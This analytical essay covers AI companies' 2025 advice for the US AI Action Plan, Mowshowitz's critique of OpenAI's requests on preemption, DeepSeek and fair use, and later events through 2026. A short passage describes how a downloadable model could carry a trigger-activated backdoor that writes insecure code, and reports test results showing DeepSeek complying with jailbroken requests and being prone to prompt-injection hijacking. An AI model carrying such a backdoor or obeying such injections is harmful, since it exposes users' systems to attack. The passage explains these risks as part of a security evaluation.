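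Anthropic did better on its other requests. The plan set up a centre where companies and the government could share information about threats to AI systems, much as Anthropic had suggested. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, welcomed the plan's call for new standards for high-security data centres. But IST noted that the standards were for military and intelligence use, and that most frontier labs remained unprepared for the most capable state hackers. On energy, the plan promised faster permits but did not adopt Anthropic's 50-gigawatt target. It also directed the statistical agencies to study AI's effects on jobs.

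It also adopted much of Anthropic's advice on the use of AI in government, though the company itself may not benefit. In *Three Labs With a Plan and a Memorandum* (June 2026), Mowshowitz read a new White House memorandum as an attempt to ensure that "Anthropic is fired forever" and that the government could use the models it had for whatever it liked. If he was right, Anthropic's restraint in March 2025 did not win it lasting goodwill.

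Trump had ordered a plan to remove burdens on industry, but his administration's attitude to such burdens later changed. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him. They agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. These commitments are voluntary, so they fall short of the legal duties in the New York bill that Mowshowitz liked. But an outside audit is more than a free action, because it costs a company money and lets outsiders look for its failings. Trump's acceptance of this burden doesn't prove he would have accepted it in March 2025, when the models were far weaker.

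### The forecast in December 2026

Powerful AI, as Anthropic defined it, has partly arrived. In mathematics, the comparison with Nobel Prize winners no longer seems exaggerated. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, and AI has since solved research problems that had been open for decades. But the definition requires this level in most disciplines, including biology and engineering, where progress depends on slow experiments and there is less evidence that AI has reached it.

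Agents now routinely use browsers, desktops and coding tools, so the requirement about digital interfaces is largely met. The requirement about physical equipment is easy to meet in a weak sense, because an agent that can use software can send commands to software-controlled equipment. It is much less clear whether an agent can run a laboratory well.

Agents are weakest at long, independent work. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but software is easier for them because they can run the program to check whether it works. They are less dependable on long assignments that have no such test, which a highly capable employee can also handle.

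The blog post's deadline of early 2027 is therefore close, and the submission's wording allows until the end of that year. Even if both dates pass with a requirement or two unmet, the forecast was good enough for a government to plan around. This weakens the defense that Anthropic's requests were modest because its timeline was too speculative to justify asking the labs for sacrifices.

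## OpenAI's submission and the complaint that it served the company

OpenAI used all 15 of the pages that OSTP allowed. Chris Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, signed the submission and framed it from the first paragraph as a contest with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The CCP, he wrote, was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and the right plan would ensure that American AI "built on democratic principles" prevailed over China's authoritarian kind. His proposals came in five parts:

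- **Preemption**, meaning federal law that overrides state law on the same subject. Companies that joined a voluntary partnership with the federal government would get relief from state AI laws.
- **Export controls.** The government would keep the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule but move many more countries into the top tier and drop the caps on their computing power. The middle tier would hold only countries that had let American chips leak to China.
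- **Copyright.** The government would defend AI training as fair use, the US doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission.
- **Infrastructure.** This covered federal financing for data centres, faster permits, new power lines and job training.
- **Government adoption.** Agencies would approve and buy AI tools faster, and pay for custom models trained on classified data.

Some of the details suit OpenAI. Federal security approval for a cloud product took 12 to 18 months, and Lehane wanted a faster route for AI tools. His suggested criteria included being an American company and having its own model in the top 20 of a recognised ranking. OpenAI would pass easily, but a start-up with a good product built on another company's model would not. However, he also proposed making AI companies give computing power to public universities, which would cost OpenAI money. Mowshowitz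 disliked that idea too, and called it a tax that made no economic sense.

In his post the following week, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "vice signaling", or advertising its own bad motives. He thought nobody would write so crudely by accident, so the company must want people to notice. His only evidence was the submission's tone, which makes this accusation harder to check than his objections to particular requests.

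### Relief from state laws

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. The state could have sued a developer that broke the rules if serious harm followed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but state legislators had introduced 781 more AI bills in 2025 by March, according to the count Lehane cited.

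Lehane proposed that companies work voluntarily with the Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, and keep the department informed about their models' risks and abilities. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models. He gave SB 1047 as his example of such a rule.

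Mowshowitz exaggerated when he read this as a demand for exemption from all liability and from existing regulations. The only protection Lehane spelled out covers one kind of state law, and only for companies in the partnership. But OpenAI's loose drafting made it easy to exaggerate. The word "including" allows for protections Lehane didn't describe, and earlier in the same section he wrote of relief from all 781 bills, many of which had nothing to do with frontier models.

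He also said the proposal made no legal sense. Lehane conceded in a footnote that only Congress can override state laws, so the White House could not deliver the main benefit alone. The proposal is incomplete but not incoherent, because the White House could ask Congress to override those laws.

A worse problem with the bargain is that OpenAI offered so little in return. Participation would be "purely voluntary and optional", and Lehane set no minimum for what a company had to test or disclose. A lab could have joined, shared very little, and escaped state requirements.

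Lehane's main argument for preemption was that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so state regulation helps China. Mowshowitz granted this, and said the advantage could be critical if America regulated as heavily as the European Union. But he pointed out that every industry would like to say any requirement helps its competitors. The argument counts equally against all rules, including those that do more good than harm.

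### DeepSeek and Huawei

Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He based the claim of control on Chinese law, which can compel the company to hand over user data, and on his fear that the CCP could force it to sabotage its models. But the Chinese state has that kind of power over every firm in the country, which is different from running them.

Mowshowitz headed his reply "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek", which is roughly accurate only for data centres in top-tier countries. Lehane listed possible security conditions for those data centres, including the exclusion of Chinese models that violated privacy or created security risks. He had already accused DeepSeek of both, so it would presumably be excluded. He did not ask for a general American ban on DeepSeek, and the worldwide ban he wanted was on "CCP-aligned AI infrastructure", such as Huawei's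 chips.

Mowshowitz thought that banning competitors tends to ruin the industry the ban is supposed to help. His example was the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. When the head of the oil company Saudi Aramco said that DeepSeek was making a big difference to the company's operations, Mowshowitz wanted American companies to offer Aramco something better.

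He also thought OpenAI had misunderstood open-weight models, since DeepSeek cannot alter a copy that somebody has already downloaded or collect data from people who run their own copy. This weakens the comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment relies on the manufacturer for software updates. But DeepSeek's own app sends whatever the user types to the company's servers in China, so Lehane's warning about privacy was sound for people who used it.

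A developer can also make a downloadable model dangerous before releasing it, by training it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then to write code with a security hole. Everyone who downloads the model gets this behaviour, and testers who don't know the phrase are unlikely to find it.

In September 2025 the renamed US AI Safety Institute reported a more ordinary problem in its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to be hijacked through prompt injection. These weaknesses are in the model's parameters, so every copy has them.

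The results support Lehane's warning against building on DeepSeek in critical infrastructure. But they seem to come from weak safety training and show no sign of sabotage. They also do not support his claim that DeepSeek's willingness to explain crimes reflects the CCP's view of American intellectual property.

### Would losing fair use end the race?

Lehane argued that training is fair use because OpenAI's models learn patterns from the works they train on and do not reproduce those works for the public. He wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers can use any data they like while American companies lose fair use.

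His actual requests were much milder. He wanted the government to discourage other countries from imposing stricter copyright rules on American firms, track how much data those firms could get, release more government data, and weigh in on court cases where it saw important principles at risk.

Mowshowitz thought the legal position was defensible, but he would prefer compulsory licensing, as with music on the radio, so that creators get paid. He called the prediction "patently absurd", arguing that "everything is power laws".

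He didn't work this out, but the arithmetic is simple. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind estimated how a language model's prediction error depends on its training. One part of the error is fixed, another shrinks as the model gets bigger, and a third shrinks as the amount of training data grows. This third part is roughly proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of data. If a lab keeps a fraction s of its data, the third part grows by a factor of 1/s^0.28. For some invented losses, this gives:

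| Share of the data lost | Increase in the data-dependent part of the error |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 91% |

The total error grows by less than this, because the other two parts stay the same. A lab that lost a fifth of its data would therefore have a slightly worse model, and could make up some of the difference by training a bigger one.

But 20% may be far too low. Nearly everything people have written in recent decades is under copyright, so a lab without fair use or licences could lose most of its text. The formula also gives every word equal weight. Losing textbooks, journalism and well-edited reference works would probably hurt a lab more than losing the same number of words from shopping sites.

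Even so, Mowshowitz was right about OpenAI's sentence. American companies without fair use could still buy licences, and Casey Newton of Platformer also thought it absurd to claim that paying for data would let China win. Mowshowitz doubted that the labs had typically obeyed such restrictions.

Alexander Doria, who works on models trained only on open data, suggested another motive for the request: OpenAI's newest products competed directly with writers, journalists and Wikipedia editors. Google had won the right to scan books partly because its search tool didn't interfere with normal book sales, and OpenAI could no longer make that argument as easily. OpenAI also had to worry about a precedent from 11 February 2025, when a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes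 the ruling as the first American decision on fair use and AI training data.

### What Mowshowitz liked, and Pressman's defence

Mowshowitz approved of several infrastructure proposals. Lehane wanted a National Transmission Highway Act, modelled on the 1956 law behind the interstate highways, because a new power line can take ten years or more. Mowshowitz fully supported it if it dealt only with approvals. He also liked the proposed AI Economic Zones because they would speed up permits, but saw their tax incentives as a handout to companies that would build anyway. He thought digitising the government's paper records was a great idea, but said it would give America no advantage over China unless the government somehow kept the data from Chinese companies.

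Mowshowitz thought John Pressman gave the best defence of the submission. Pressman admitted that parts of it were embarrassing. But he argued that because the Trump administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there, anyone should have expected a nationalistic answer that also asked for favours.

Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI had strategic reasons to write this way, but he refused to excuse it. "When people tell you who they are, you should believe them," he wrote. He had been gentler with Anthropic for tailoring its advice to the same audience. The difference in treatment is partly justified, because Anthropic left out things it believed, while OpenAI made a prediction that Mowshowitz thought OpenAI knew was false. OSTP's question didn't require that prediction, and Anthropic had answered without it.

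OpenAI's next letter to OSTP gives some idea of which requests it really cared about. In October 2025 Lehane (2025) again asked for preemption, through Congress, for companies that worked with the renamed AI Safety Institute. This time he tied it to "critical safety testing" and welcomed state experiments on matters such as child safety. He didn't mention copyright. The letter was mostly about energy, so the omission doesn't prove much, but a company that expected to lose the race without fair use might have mentioned it.

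### Google and Meta

Google asked for similar favours. According to the Center for AI Safety, it too wanted state laws on frontier models to be preempted and training to count as fair use. It was more explicit than OpenAI about liability, arguing that developers should not be responsible when customers misuse their models. Newton pointed out that this would apply even if someone used Google's Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

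Meta asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted data is fair use. Most of its submission opposed export controls on open-weight models, the kind of model Meta released. Like OpenAI, Meta cited DeepSeek to support policies it had wanted before DeepSeek became famous.

Newton counted the word "safety" once in OpenAI's submission, once in Google's and never in Meta's. OpenAI's submission actually uses it three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute and twice in a line about international standards. None of these mentions introduces a proposal to make models safer.

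### State laws, Chinese models and fair use since then

Congress came close to giving the companies more than OpenAI had requested. A 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Three weeks later, in the AI Action Plan, the administration threatened to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules but said it would not interfere with "prudent laws". Trump called for a single federal standard at the plan's launch, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then California had passed a milder successor to SB 1047 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

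In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group still thought the bill did too little. A draft from Senate negotiators in September would also override state laws, but it would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Both drafts combine preemption with binding duties on companies, which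 OpenAI had not offered to accept in March 2025.

Restrictions on DeepSeek would have come even without OpenAI. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reported that two members of Congress had introduced a bill on 7 February 2025 to ban it from government devices, and that some states were acting too. In late July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed using them. The department published the order only in October, when China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, according to Chan's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (2026). The order does not affect private computers or personal use, as Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek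 from their systems* (2026) noted.

The department's reasons included the location of DeepSeek's servers and the Chinese government's possible access to American data. Those are good reasons to keep the app off government computers, but they are much weaker for an American product that runs a downloaded copy of the model on American servers, as Mowshowitz had argued in 2025. The better reason to avoid such a product is that the model is poor at resisting malicious instructions.

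The plan left copyright questions to the courts, although Trump said in July 2025 that copyright should not apply to AI training. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup had ruled in a case that authors brought against Anthropic. He found that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Meta also won a similar case in June, but both rulings depended on the evidence in each case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*, so neither settled the law for everyone.

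On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on the question, and it upheld the decision against the AI company Ross. Ross had trained its search tool on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at the legal database Westlaw write for court opinions. The court called this use "minimally transformative at best", because Ross was building a rival to Westlaw, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Ross lost even though it had cited a Justice Department statement in its defence, so the government support that OpenAI had asked for may not count for much in court. Westlaw's owner disputed the statement's relevance, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

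The judges stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, but lawyers expect other courts to test the reasoning on generative systems soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Doria's point would then matter a great deal, because a chatbot that answers questions people once took to a newspaper looks more like Ross's tool than a chatbot that helps them fix a spreadsheet does. Nobody has been able to test OpenAI's prediction, because American labs have never lost fair use entirely.

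### Why he called the finished plan "pretty good"

After reading the companies' advice, Mowshowitz feared that the AI Action Plan would do more harm than good. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025), he reviewed the plan item by item and supported most of it. He was especially pleased with its provisions for safety research, testing frontier models and recruiting leading AI researchers, and he also liked the stricter chip enforcement and the DNA screening. He thought the people who wrote the plan knew what they were doing, and thanked Dean Ball by name.

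People who feared AI and people who mocked that fear both welcomed the plan. Mowshowitz thought this was partly because its actions pleased those who were afraid, while its rhetoric pleased those who mocked them. He also argued, as he had about Anthropic's advice, that better security would help America win even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe.

He still worried that the administration might call any state rule "burdensome", including New York's RAISE Act, and that it might use its ban on ideological bias in the AI it buys to impose its own views. His larger complaint was that the plan never mentioned artificial general intelligence or the risk of losing control of AI, and that many of its precautions had no force behind them. Overall, he called the plan "insufficient but helpful".

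He had said something similar about Anthropic's advice, yet treated it as a disappointment. He judged Anthropic by what a company with its beliefs should have asked for, and the plan by what he thought this White House could be persuaded to approve.
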